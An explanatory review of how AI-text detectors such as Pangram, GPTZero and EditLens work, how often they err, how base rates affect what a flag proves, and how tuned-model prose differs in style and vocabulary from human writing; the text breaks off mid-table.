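Pangram 4, released in July 2026, can also mark which parts of a document look machine-written. The *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) lists better handling of mixed human and machine writing among the detector's main improvements. According to *Pangram 4*, Utomo's (2026) summary of the company's model card, the detector splits a document into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and classifies every token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. It also estimates the overall AI involvement in each window. It then combines these estimates into the most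 probable sequence of labels and rounds them to whole sentences, with each label covering a run of at least about two sentences.

A paragraph's label therefore depends partly on its neighbours. Utomo quotes a teacher who used an earlier version of the detector to scan a student's work in overlapping sections and saw the same paragraphs change from green to red.

### What GPTZero really does

Published descriptions of GPTZero contradict each other. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of LLM-Generated Texts* (2025) calls it a training-based detector but also describes it as using perplexity and "burstiness" (how much the sentences vary). GPTZero's FAQ lists both measures among the things AI detectors look for. Russell and colleagues instead describe it as a classifier that goes through a document sentence by sentence.

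Adam and colleagues describe GPTZero as a deep-learning classifier trained on labelled examples. They chose this design because it outperformed likelihood methods on text similar to the training data. The claim that it relies on perplexity is probably left over from the tool's early days. The exact architecture is secret, so the current version could still use perplexity somewhere, but the paper doesn't describe any such use.

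GPTZero sorts documents into human, AI and mixed. It divides the AI category into purely machine-written text, human text that a model has polished, and machine text that a model has paraphrased. The mixed category removes an ambiguity in detectors that give only one percentage, where "50% AI" could mean either that half the document is machine-written or that the classification of the whole document is uncertain.

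The network learns two tasks together, classifying the whole document and classifying each sentence. Its training objective adds up the errors on both:

L = L<sub>document</sub> + α L<sub>sentence</sub>

The constant α sets how much the sentence errors count.

GPTZero's training collection has about 28 million documents, more than half of them news. Adam and colleagues had to clean it of accidental clues to which texts were machine-written. In one public dataset, the human scientific papers were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the machine versions had normal formatting. A classifier trained on that dataset could score very well by checking for capital letters, but this would not help it classify a normally formatted essay.

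### Scoring degrees of editing

Sentence labels make sense when a person writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, but much less so when a chatbot rewrites a person's paragraph, because every sentence then has the person's ideas in the chatbot's words. For this case, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) built *EditLens*, which estimates how much a model has changed a human text on a scale from 0 to 1.

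The training data consists of human texts that chatbots edited using a set of 303 instructions, ranging from fixing mistakes to making the text more descriptive. Two measures calculate how far each edited text is from its original. The first turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and takes the distance between the lists. The second calculates the share of phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the original. Deleting sentences doesn't count as a change on the second measure, since every remaining phrase still has its match.

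Thai and colleagues checked the measures against human judgment. Three people who read a lot of AI text compared pairs of edited versions of the same text and chose the more heavily edited one. Agreement among the readers and either measure was decent but far from complete, at about 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When someone uses EditLens, the original text is not available, so the network learns to predict the amount of change from the edited text alone. The best version divides the scale into four intervals, gives each a probability and takes the weighted average. If it splits the probability equally between two neighbouring intervals, the score falls halfway between them.

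A score of 0.3 means a modest estimated amount of AI editing, not a 30% chance that a machine wrote the text. The cut-offs vary between versions. According to its model card, *Pangram 3.3* (2026), which uses EditLens technology, classifies text scoring up to 0.25 as human and text scoring 0.75 or higher as AI. In an outside study, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), the cut-offs for a Llama version of EditLens were 0.16 and 0.63.

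That study also gives an idea of what an editing detector can pick up on. "Notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times. EditLens can use such words because it works on the raw text, while the study's 14 measures of style don't capture them.

A single score for a whole text can't show where the editing happened. An essay with one completely rewritten paragraph could get the same score as one that a model edited lightly throughout. *MixDetect* (2026) instead predicts a score for each word. The totals of these scores rank texts almost as EditLens does, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 in two versions. They rise when a model edits a text further, fall when a person edits machine text, and barely change when one person edits another's writing. This last result matters because a detector of AI editing would be much less useful if it reacted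 to editing in general.

### What happens inside Pangram

In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Pangram researchers Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) examined the inside of their own classifier, Pangram 3.3.2. As a text passes through the network, each layer turns it into a new list of 5,120 numbers. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the lists from different layers. If a probe can tell human from machine text using one layer's numbers, the distinction must already be present there in a simple form.

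They used 500 documents and kept a fifth of them for testing. The probe's accuracy was 0.83 after layer 2 and 1.0 by layer 24. The layer 2 result fits their observation that just counting words often works well enough to detect machine text.

These findings come from the detector's maker, and the test was small and easy. A perfect score on 100 documents is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The documents came from the same sources as Pangram's training data, although the network had not trained on those particular documents.

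The researchers were more surprised that documents clustered by the model that wrote them. Pangram's training labels didn't include the source model, yet a probe could identify which of six model families, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, a text came from with up to 91% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. Evidently the network had learned differences between chatbots while learning to tell their writing from people's.

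Detection doesn't seem to depend on identifying the family. In Pangram 3.2, the family information faded after layer 12, but that version distinguished human from machine text better than 3.1 in the company's internal tests. The probes can't show which features of the writing matter, so they don't explain why Pangram flags a particular essay.

### Asking a chatbot

The newest chatbots can match these specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot a document and asked it to list its main observations, with quotations, and then to judge separately who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Across 61 models, accuracy increased with general capability, with a correlation of 0.94.

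The written reasons make a verdict easier to question, but some of them are bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in the text from before chatbots existed as proof that a person wrote it. When it used that argument on prose a model had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

### What a classifier learns

A trained classifier learns the differences between the human and machine texts in its training set. Those differences may not hold for human and machine writing in general.

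Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) show formally in *Hitting a Moving Target* that many rules can separate the same training texts perfectly and still disagree about machine text of a new kind. Suppose the chatbots in the training set all overuse "notably" and never misspell anything. A rule about "notably" and a rule about spelling would both classify the training texts perfectly. If the next chatbot stops using "notably", only the spelling rule still works. Perfect training accuracy doesn't show which rule the classifier has learned.

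Pangram had a similar problem when GPT-5.4 came out. Ren and colleagues found that it labelled only 34% of the new model's texts as AI-generated or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. The usual remedy is to train the detector on the new model's output, and Pangram's model card for version 3.3 lists better detection of GPT-5.4 and later models among the improvements.

Detectors can sometimes recognise text from models they weren't trained on. Emi and Spero tested Pangram on seven open models that were absent from its training data, and it caught at least 99.6% of the texts from each at a 1% false positive rate. GPTZero also says its detector often recognises new models without an update. But all seven models in the Pangram test were tuned, and they may have written much like the chatbots in its training data.

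The human writing in the training set matters just as much as the AI writing. When Emi and Spero left all emails out of Pangram's training, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron. After they added most of the Enron emails, it made no errors on 1,000 others. Human writing also changes over time. Ren and colleagues used abstracts from 2010 to train a different method, which estimates how much of a collection is machine-written. It attributed 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020 to language models, when the true figure was presumably close to zero.

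Mirror prompts also limit the machine-written half of the training set. Base models don't reliably follow requests such as "Write a four-star review of this restaurant", so this half tends to come from tuned models. A classifier trained on it is unlikely to learn what base-model text looks like. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that GPTZero can generalise poorly to GPT-2 and OPT. They describe these as lower-quality models, but both are also base models.

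## How often are detectors wrong, and what does a positive result prove?

On ordinary chatbot prose, the best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes. A flag on a particular text can still be weak evidence, because its strength also depends on how common machine text is among the texts being checked and on how someone chose that text to check.

### Accuracy on ordinary chatbot prose

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, with RoBERTa, a free classifier trained on GPT-2's output. They collected 1,992 pre-2020 human passages from news, blogs, novels, résumés, Amazon reviews and restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, similar in length and content.

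The researchers first gave each detector the threshold that worked best for each genre, then tried the same threshold on everything. The ranges below cover the different genres and models.

| Detector | Human texts flagged, best thresholds | Machine texts missed, best thresholds | Human texts flagged, threshold 0.5 | Machine texts missed, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0% | 1–3% |
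| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0.7% | 0.3–3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.1% | 3–37% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 95% | 0.5–2% |

The "best threshold" results make the detectors look more accurate than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they tested. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels, and a teacher wouldn't know to set those values. With a single threshold, Pangram and GPTZero still did well. OriginalityAI flagged almost no human texts but missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. RoBERTa flagged nearly everything, so it missed few machine texts.

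Detectors did worse on short passages. With the best thresholds, Pangram made no mistakes on novels and résumés, which were several hundred words or longer, and its few mistakes were mostly on reviews. GPTZero missed 20% of Gemini's restaurant reviews under 50 words and Pangram missed 7%, though these samples were small. OriginalityAI returned an error for some passages that short.

An institution that mainly fears false accusations can start by setting a maximum false positive rate, which Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap. With a cap of 0.5%, which allows nine false flags in 1,992 human passages, only Pangram stayed under the limit without missing much more machine text. They also tried a cap of 0.01%, but their sample is too small to test it, because even a detector that flagged none of the 1,992 passages could have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.15%.

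A smaller audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), found no errors of either kind when it tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human and 200 machine texts. The texts were a mix of research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. With 200 texts of each kind, error rates above about 1.5% are unlikely.

The same two detectors seemed to do much worse when Allaham and Diakopoulos tried them on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishers of "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine-written content. Pangram classified 31% of the articles as human, and GPTZero 30%. These are the miss rates if every article was machine-written, but nobody knows whether that is true. The reported counts imply that both detectors classified the same 23 articles as human. Both could be wrong about those articles, or people could have written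 some of them.

### Pangram 4's published error rates

Glickenhaus and colleagues report that Pangram 4 has a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human document in 24,000, and a false negative rate of 0.3396%. Kharisma (2026) writes in *Pangram 4 review* that these figures apply to long English texts in complete sentences. Pangram's own tests found higher false negative rates in some other languages, including 5.3% in Urdu. Texts under 50 words, code, technical manuals and templated writing are outside the detector's scope.

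Glickenhaus and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.9916, which is too low for the two error rates. A detector that catches 99.66% of machine texts while flagging almost no human ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.996. The figures probably come from different test sets or different scores.

An outside test supports the false positive rate of 0.0041%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages archived before 2022, when very little text on the web was machine-written. It flagged two, a rate of 0.01%. With so few errors, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

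The miss rate looks less certain. Visokay and colleagues also tested Pangram 4 on RAID, a public collection of texts from many models, mostly from around 2023. Their figures imply that it missed about 13% of the machine-written texts. Pangram reports a miss rate of 0.93% for version 3.3 on a random sample of the same collection. The two tests may have used different parts of RAID, but nobody has explained the gap. Pangram 4 also missed 29% of the machine-written texts in a non-English collection.

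Detectors also miss more AI text when new chatbots come out, as Pangram did with GPT-5.4. Pangram acknowledged the same problem with Anthropic's latest models. None of these figures covers a model imitating a particular author, which Epoch AI tested in 2026.

Other companies publish higher false positive rates. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* lists 1% for GPTZero and 0.2% for Copyleaks, but says GPTZero's rate was 2% in Pangram's own test. Pangram competes with GPTZero, so that result deserves some suspicion. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that GPTZero confidently mislabeled only 0.1 to 0.3% of admissions essays from before ChatGPT as AI.

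### Free detectors and the results of 2023

Free, open-source detectors are usually much worse. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) tested seven of them, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on four tuned models and on kinds of text that the detectors' developers had not used. At a 1% false positive rate, in the worst cases they caught none of the machine texts. On one task, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.89 caught fewer than 20%.

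A threshold that produces few false positives on a benchmark can produce many more on other text. Visokay and colleagues used an open version of Pangram's detector, with a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, the detector flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. The open version flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 pages sampled, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those 1,593.

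Detection got much of its bad reputation in 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-generated but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the results. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

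Commercial detectors made many mistakes in early 2024. In a benchmark by Emi and Spero, OriginalityAI flagged 9% of human texts as AI-generated, and GPTZero missed 10% of machine texts. Emi and Spero were promoting their own product, but the other 2023 results make these figures believable. Detectors were then too unreliable to justify accusing students. Concluding the same about commercial detectors in late 2026 would require newer evidence, but many free detectors haven't improved.

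### How likely is a flag to be right?

The chance that a flagged text is really machine-written depends not only on the detector's false positive rate but also on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts among all those checked.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A school runs it on 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are machine-written. The detector flags 990 machine-written essays and 90 human ones, so a flag is right about 92% of the time. If only 100 of the essays are machine-written, it flags 99 of those and 99 human essays, so a flag is right half the time.

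In general, if b is the base rate, s is the share of machine texts caught and f is the false positive rate, then

P(machine-written, given a flag) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The table uses s = 99%.

| Base rate | Flags that are right, f = 1% | Flags that are right, f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

The false positive rate matters far more here than the miss rate. If 1% of texts are machine-written and the false positive rate is 0.01%, a detector that catches only half of the machine texts would still be right about 98% of the texts it flags. A school that wants to avoid false accusations can therefore tolerate many misses.

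Choosing the base rate is harder than doing the calculation. For an essay from 2017, the base rate is practically zero, so a flag is almost certainly false however good the detector is. For a take-home essay in a class where half the students use chatbots, it may be 50%. It also depends on other evidence, and is much lower for students who can show a week of drafts than for students who pasted in the whole essay a minute before the deadline.

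A detector clearing a text doesn't prove that a person wrote it. If half of a class's essays are machine-written and the detector misses 30% of those, about 23% of the essays it clears are machine-written.

A second detector adds a lot of evidence if it makes different mistakes from the first. Across 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found 5,278 that both Binoculars and the open Pangram detector wrongly flagged, close to the 5,422 expected if the two detectors' errors were unrelated. If two detectors each flag 1% of human texts and their errors are unrelated, both will flag only 0.01% of those texts. But commercial classifiers trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes, in which case flags from three of them could be little more evidence than a flag from one.

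### One flag among many checks

Published error rates are usually per document, so someone who submits several documents is more likely to be falsely flagged at least once. In the admissions study, where each applicant wrote at least five essays, GPTZero wrongly gave a confident "AI" verdict to at least one essay from 0.8% of the pre-ChatGPT applicants. Pangram wrongly gave an "AI" verdict to at least one essay from 0.3% of them. If "mixed" verdicts are also counted, Pangram falsely flagged 12% of the 2022 applicants.

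Checking one long text in pieces has the same effect. In July 2026, a reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in an essay from the previous year. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram classified one section of about 300 words as 100% AI with high confidence. He then ran the whole essay of about 5,000 words, and Pangram classified it as 100% human, also with high confidence. When he split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram classified those as human too.

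These verdicts can't all be right. DeBoer says he never uses language models to write or edit. If that's true, only the verdict on the section was wrong. He also found that he could change Pangram's verdict on a passage by surrounding it with human or machine text, because Pangram's labels depend partly on the neighbouring text.

A 5,000-word essay contains about 17 sections of 300 words. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written sections, and its errors are independent, it has a 16% chance of flagging at least one section of a human-written essay. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the chance is under 0.2%. But a writer with 500 such essays online has published 8,500 sections, and a critic who checked them all should expect about one false flag even at 0.01%.

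Many readers also misread the percentage. As deBoer explains, "100% AI" is the share of the text that Pangram attributes to a model. Pangram reports its confidence in a separate label, so a "100% AI" result can still be wrong.

Short texts give a detector less evidence. Masrour's *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?* uses the example of "delve", which both people and chatbots write. A few surrounding words aren't enough to tell which of them wrote it, so Pangram requires at least 50 words. A sentence or two from an email or social media post is usually too short for a verdict.

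### What disputed cases can show

Outsiders cannot check most of the famous claims of false accusation. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) interviewed Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. She says she wrote all of it herself, and has since changed her style. In October 2026 the writer Vauhini Vara argued in *The Atlantic* that the short story that won that year's Caine Prize for African Writing seemed to be machine-written. The story's author has responded publicly. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) uses this dispute to discuss what a detector's "accuracy" means for a single text.

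If McGraw and deBoer are telling the truth, their cases prove that false positives happen to professional writers, but not how often. People whose writing a detector labels human have nothing to report to a journalist, and people who did use a chatbot have a reason to deny it. Measuring the rate requires a large number of texts known to be human-written, such as those from before ChatGPT.

Surveys of accused people have a similar weakness. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers, so the burden may be unequal. But the survey doesn't show how many of the accusations were false, or how many began with a detector rather than a teacher's hunch.

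### Are detectors biased against some writers?

Non-native writers had good reason to complain about the detectors of 2023. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had unusually low perplexity, probably because the writers used a small range of common words. Liang and colleagues confirmed the link by having ChatGPT change the wording. The detectors flagged fewer TOEFL essays after it made their vocabulary sound more native, and more of the American essays after it simplified theirs.

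The best newer evidence is more reassuring. The admissions study found no evidence of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or people who had taken TOEFL or IELTS, another English test. They were applying to a competitive master's programme, so their English was probably better than most learners'. Pangram also says version 3.3 produces fewer false positives on non-native English, which implies that the previous version produced some.

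Free detectors differ widely in how often they wrongly flag human writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers that a commercial editing service had received between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT 25%, RoBERTa 93%, and a simple method based on word predictability 100%. These figures show how badly a detector can fail on academic English with its default settings, but they don't measure bias against non-native speakers because there were no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison.

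Park and colleagues also tested a version of each manuscript that a professional human editor had corrected. The corrections made Fast-DetectGPT flag more manuscripts and another detector, MAGE, flag fewer. Heavier editing generally moved the scores further. Since the author and content hadn't changed and no chatbot had rewritten anything, these detectors must have been reacting to style.

Autistic writers have also reported false accusations, and some suspect that their formal or repetitive style is the reason. To test this, Chambers and Kelley ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut every post to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small but unlikely to be chance. However, they used the detector that OpenAI released for GPT-2 in 2019, which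 works very differently from Pangram or GPTZero, and they had to infer who was autistic from the forums people posted in. The result is a good reason to run the same test on current detectors.

Bias can also come from the type of document. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* describes research in which literature reviews were especially likely to be falsely flagged as AI-generated, presumably because they are formulaic. Pangram warns that version 3.3 of its detector makes more mistakes on lists, instructions, reference sections and templated text.

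### Edited, translated and dictated text

Much real writing is part human and part machine-written, unlike the texts discussed so far. A detector can classify the wording of such a text correctly and still mislead people about its author.

Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, imagines two researchers who end up with identical text. One has a chatbot construct an argument and accepts it without checking. The other develops and tests the argument in a long exchange with the chatbot, then asks it to write the result up. No detector, however accurate, could distinguish the two cases, because the words are the same. Las Vergnas concludes that anyone who wants to judge the intellectual work should look at records of the process, such as drafts and chat logs.

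If someone writes an article in Korean and a model translates it into English, the model chooses every English word but contributes none of the argument. Las Vergnas notes that the model card for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope. With dictation, how much of the wording is the speaker's depends on the software, which may only remove hesitations or may rewrite every sentence. None of the tests described here gives a separate error rate for dictated transcripts.

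People may not notice how much of a chatbot's style remains after they edit its draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people work on texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote some texts alone. For others, they supplied the details and edited a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini to sound like themselves. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style and lowered Pangram's scores, but on a computer measure of style, the edited texts remained closer to chatbot text than to the person's unaided writing. Participants still rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as their unaided writing. Some people who sincerely say "I wrote this" after a detector flags their text may therefore have started from a chatbot's draft.

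Detectors also disagree about text that people write with chatbots. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts written with current chatbots, which had typically produced 77% of the text. The open Pangram detector flagged 94% of these texts, while Binoculars flagged 34%.

"AI-generated" is clearest when it describes text in which a model composed most of the sentences. Text that a model edited or translated needs its own label, because rules about AI forbid different things. GPTZero's "AI" category includes human drafts that a model has rewritten. Correctly flagging such a draft would reveal a violation in the master's programme, which had banned all use of generative AI, but might not at a journal that lets authors use chatbots to improve their English.

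### How much published text is machine-written?

Several researchers have used detectors to estimate how much of what people read comes from a model. A false positive matters less here than in an accusation, because it is possible to correct a total for errors without knowing which texts the detector got wrong. If f is the false positive rate and s is the share of machine texts caught, the simplest correction is

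true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

If a detector with a false positive rate (f) of 4.5% and a sensitivity (s) of 72% flags 5% of pages, only about 0.7% of the pages are AI-generated, and about nine in ten flags are false. If it flags 20%, about 23% are AI-generated, because the detector misses more AI-generated pages than it falsely flags human-written ones.

Visokay and colleagues applied a version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages, using separate error rates for different kinds of page. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The estimated share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive.

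A figure like this counts pages, including those that a person wrote and a model revised, so it doesn't mean that machines wrote a quarter of the web. The choice of what to count can greatly change the result. For *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) ran Pangram on economics papers using free credits from the company. Almost 50% of the papers on the preprint server arXiv had at least one 300-word passage that Pangram classified as AI, as did about 25% of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Almost no papers from 2022 did, so false positives can't explain much of the rise. But a 10,000-word paper has about 33 passages of that length, so one flagged passage is only 3% of the paper. The author may have asked a chatbot to polish one paragraph of the introduction.

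| Texts | What counts towards the share | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, August 2026 | Pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text, corrected for errors | 24% |
| Economics papers on arXiv | Papers with at least one flagged 300-word passage | almost 50% |
| Sources cited by four AI search engines | Sources flagged as likely AI | 16% |
| Admissions essays, 2025 | Essays flagged as AI | 29% |
| The same essays, by applicant | Applicants with at least one flagged essay | 56% |

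The last two rows describe the same essays and the same detector, GPTZero. The share nearly doubles when the researchers count applicants instead of essays, because many applicants used AI for only some of their essays. The figure for AI search engines comes from Allaham and Diakopoulos, who checked 19,154 sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It ranged from 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot, and they treat it as a minimum because Pangram seemed to miss some articles on the slop sites.

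## How does the prose of tuned models differ from human and base-model prose?

Tuned models write denser, more noun-heavy prose than people do, and they tend to keep that style even in a film script or a blog post. Base models stay closer to human averages. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared human, base-model and tuned-model prose by having the models continue human texts.

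### The continuation experiment

Reinhart's team collected 12,000 English texts from six genres: academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, speech, and TV and film scripts. From each text they took two consecutive passages of about 500 words each. They gave each model the first passage, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style and tone, and compared the result with the human author's second passage. Because both continue the same opening, they should differ little in topic or genre.

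The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of two sizes of Llama 3. All six produced a usable continuation for 8,290 of the texts. The researchers counted 66 features of grammar and style that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to compare genres. The table gives some of the largest differences, with each model's rate as a percentage of the human rate.

| Feature | Example | Human uses per 1,000 words (approx.) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B, tuned | Llama 3 70B, base |
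|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "*Waving to the crowd*, she left" | 1.7 | 527% | 261% | 102% |
| "That" relative clause | "a law *that bans smoking*" | 2.1 | 263% | 173% | 68% |
| Nominalisation | "development", "robustness" | 14.6 | 214% | 151% | 91% |
| Pair of words joined by "and" | "quick and easy" | 6.1 | 194% | 170% | 97% |
| Passive with no agent | "the window was broken" | 7.8 | 53% | 89% | 98% |
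| "Because" | | 1.5 | 20% | 38% | 105% |

The four tuned models used participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate. One GPT-4o sentence has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The models also used nominalisations, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate.

The base version of Llama 3 70B differed from human writing by more than a factor of two on only one of the 66 features, the split infinitive. The tuned version differed by that much on eight, and GPT-4o on ten. Most of the base version's other differences made its prose more conversational. It used "I" and "we" 27% more often than people did, and it dropped "that" (as in "I think he left") about 50% more often. The 70B models were no closer to human style overall than the 8B ones.

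Individual passages can still be classified accurately when their features are human-like on average. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers on the 66 features and tested them on a second collection of texts. A random forest, which can use combinations of features, distinguished model passages from human ones with 94.6% accuracy for the 70B base model, 93.5% for its tuned version and 98.4% for GPT-4o. A simpler classifier that only adds up the features reached 75%, 90% and 95%, respectively. So post-training makes the differences simpler and easier to describe, but the base model's text still differed from human text in how its features combined.

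Other researchers have found similar differences in more models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared seven tuned open models with human writing in five genres, and all seven differed from the human writing in every genre. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) repeated the continuation design with many more models. According to *llm style*, Reinhart's annotated reading list, most shifted towards information-dense prose, though by very different amounts, and the models matched Czech style much worse than English.

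Tuned models also impose this style on writing they help with. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and a third more adjectives. Even when the models were supposed to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56%.

### Favourite words

GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, with "tapestry" appearing in 23% of its continuations. The tuned Llama 3 70B used "unease" at 63 times the human rate and "palpable" at 47 times. The models used these words in news and academic prose as well as in fiction, where they would be unremarkable.

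The base models' lists of overused words look accidental. The 70B base version's most overused word was "bananas". The 8B base version's was "Deborah", largely because one document repeated the name 308 times.

Reinhart and colleagues knew which texts were machine-written. With published papers nobody does, so Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. For each word, they measured the share of 2024 biomedical abstracts that contained it, p. They then extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 forward to get the share they would have expected in 2024, q. They measured excess in two ways:

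gap: δ = p − q

ratio: r = p / q

Suppose a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022, a trend that predicts 1.3% for 2024. If the actual share in 2024 was 5.3%, the gap is 4 percentage points and the ratio is about 4. The ratio is useful for finding rare words such as "delves," which had a ratio of 28, and the gap for finding common words such as "potential," which had a gap of 5.2 points.

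New words enter the scientific literature every year, usually to describe new subjects. Nearly all the excess words of 2021 were about subjects, such as "pandemic". Among the excess words of 2024, Kobak and colleagues found 379 style words, of which 66% were verbs and 14% adjectives. A new disease or technique doesn't explain the increased use of a word like "underscores" by so many biologists.

The gap also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that went through a chatbot. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and chatbots caused the rise, they must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a list raises the minimum. A list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "within", gave 13.4%, and a separate list of 291 rare words gave 13.6%. Kobak and colleagues put the minimum at 13.5%.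 The true share could be higher, because some chatbot text contains none of the listed words. It could be somewhat lower if people have started using those words themselves, though they expect that effect to be small.

### How "delve" faded

The best-known sign of AI-generated text has already lost much of its value. For *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms. The table shows the share of articles containing each word.

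| Word | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| robust | 16.7% | 19.3% | 28.6% | 41.8% |

Thirty of the 80 terms became less common between 2024 and 2025. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that the decline in academic papers began around April 2024, while words less notorious as signs of AI writing, such as "significant", kept becoming more common. Companies updating their models and authors deleting words that people now mock probably both contributed, but these counts don't show how much each did.

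Chatbots were poor at identifying the words they overuse. When Thelwall and Kousha asked ChatGPT and Gemini for terms to add to the list, the suggestions included "moreover", "furthermore", "thus" and "importantly", all of which were less common in 2025 than in 2021.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched much more broadly, tracking 14,484 common English words through 2.5 million papers. After 2022, 796 words surged, 71 rose and then fell, as "delve" did, and 199 declined. The declining words were plain ones such as "good", "happen" and "bigger". Vocabulary changed most in computer science and hardly at all in mathematics.

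### Contrasts, triads and endings

As "delve" became less common, phrases that define a thing by what it isn't became more common. Recent models often write "X rather than Y", "X, not Y" and "not X but Y". In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted these phrases in papers on natural language processing, the field that studies language models. "Rather than" rose from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026, while "instead of", which has a similar meaning, became less common.

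They also gave models the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019 and asked for complete papers.

| Author of the paper | "Rather than" per 1,000 words | "X, not Y" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, 2019 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
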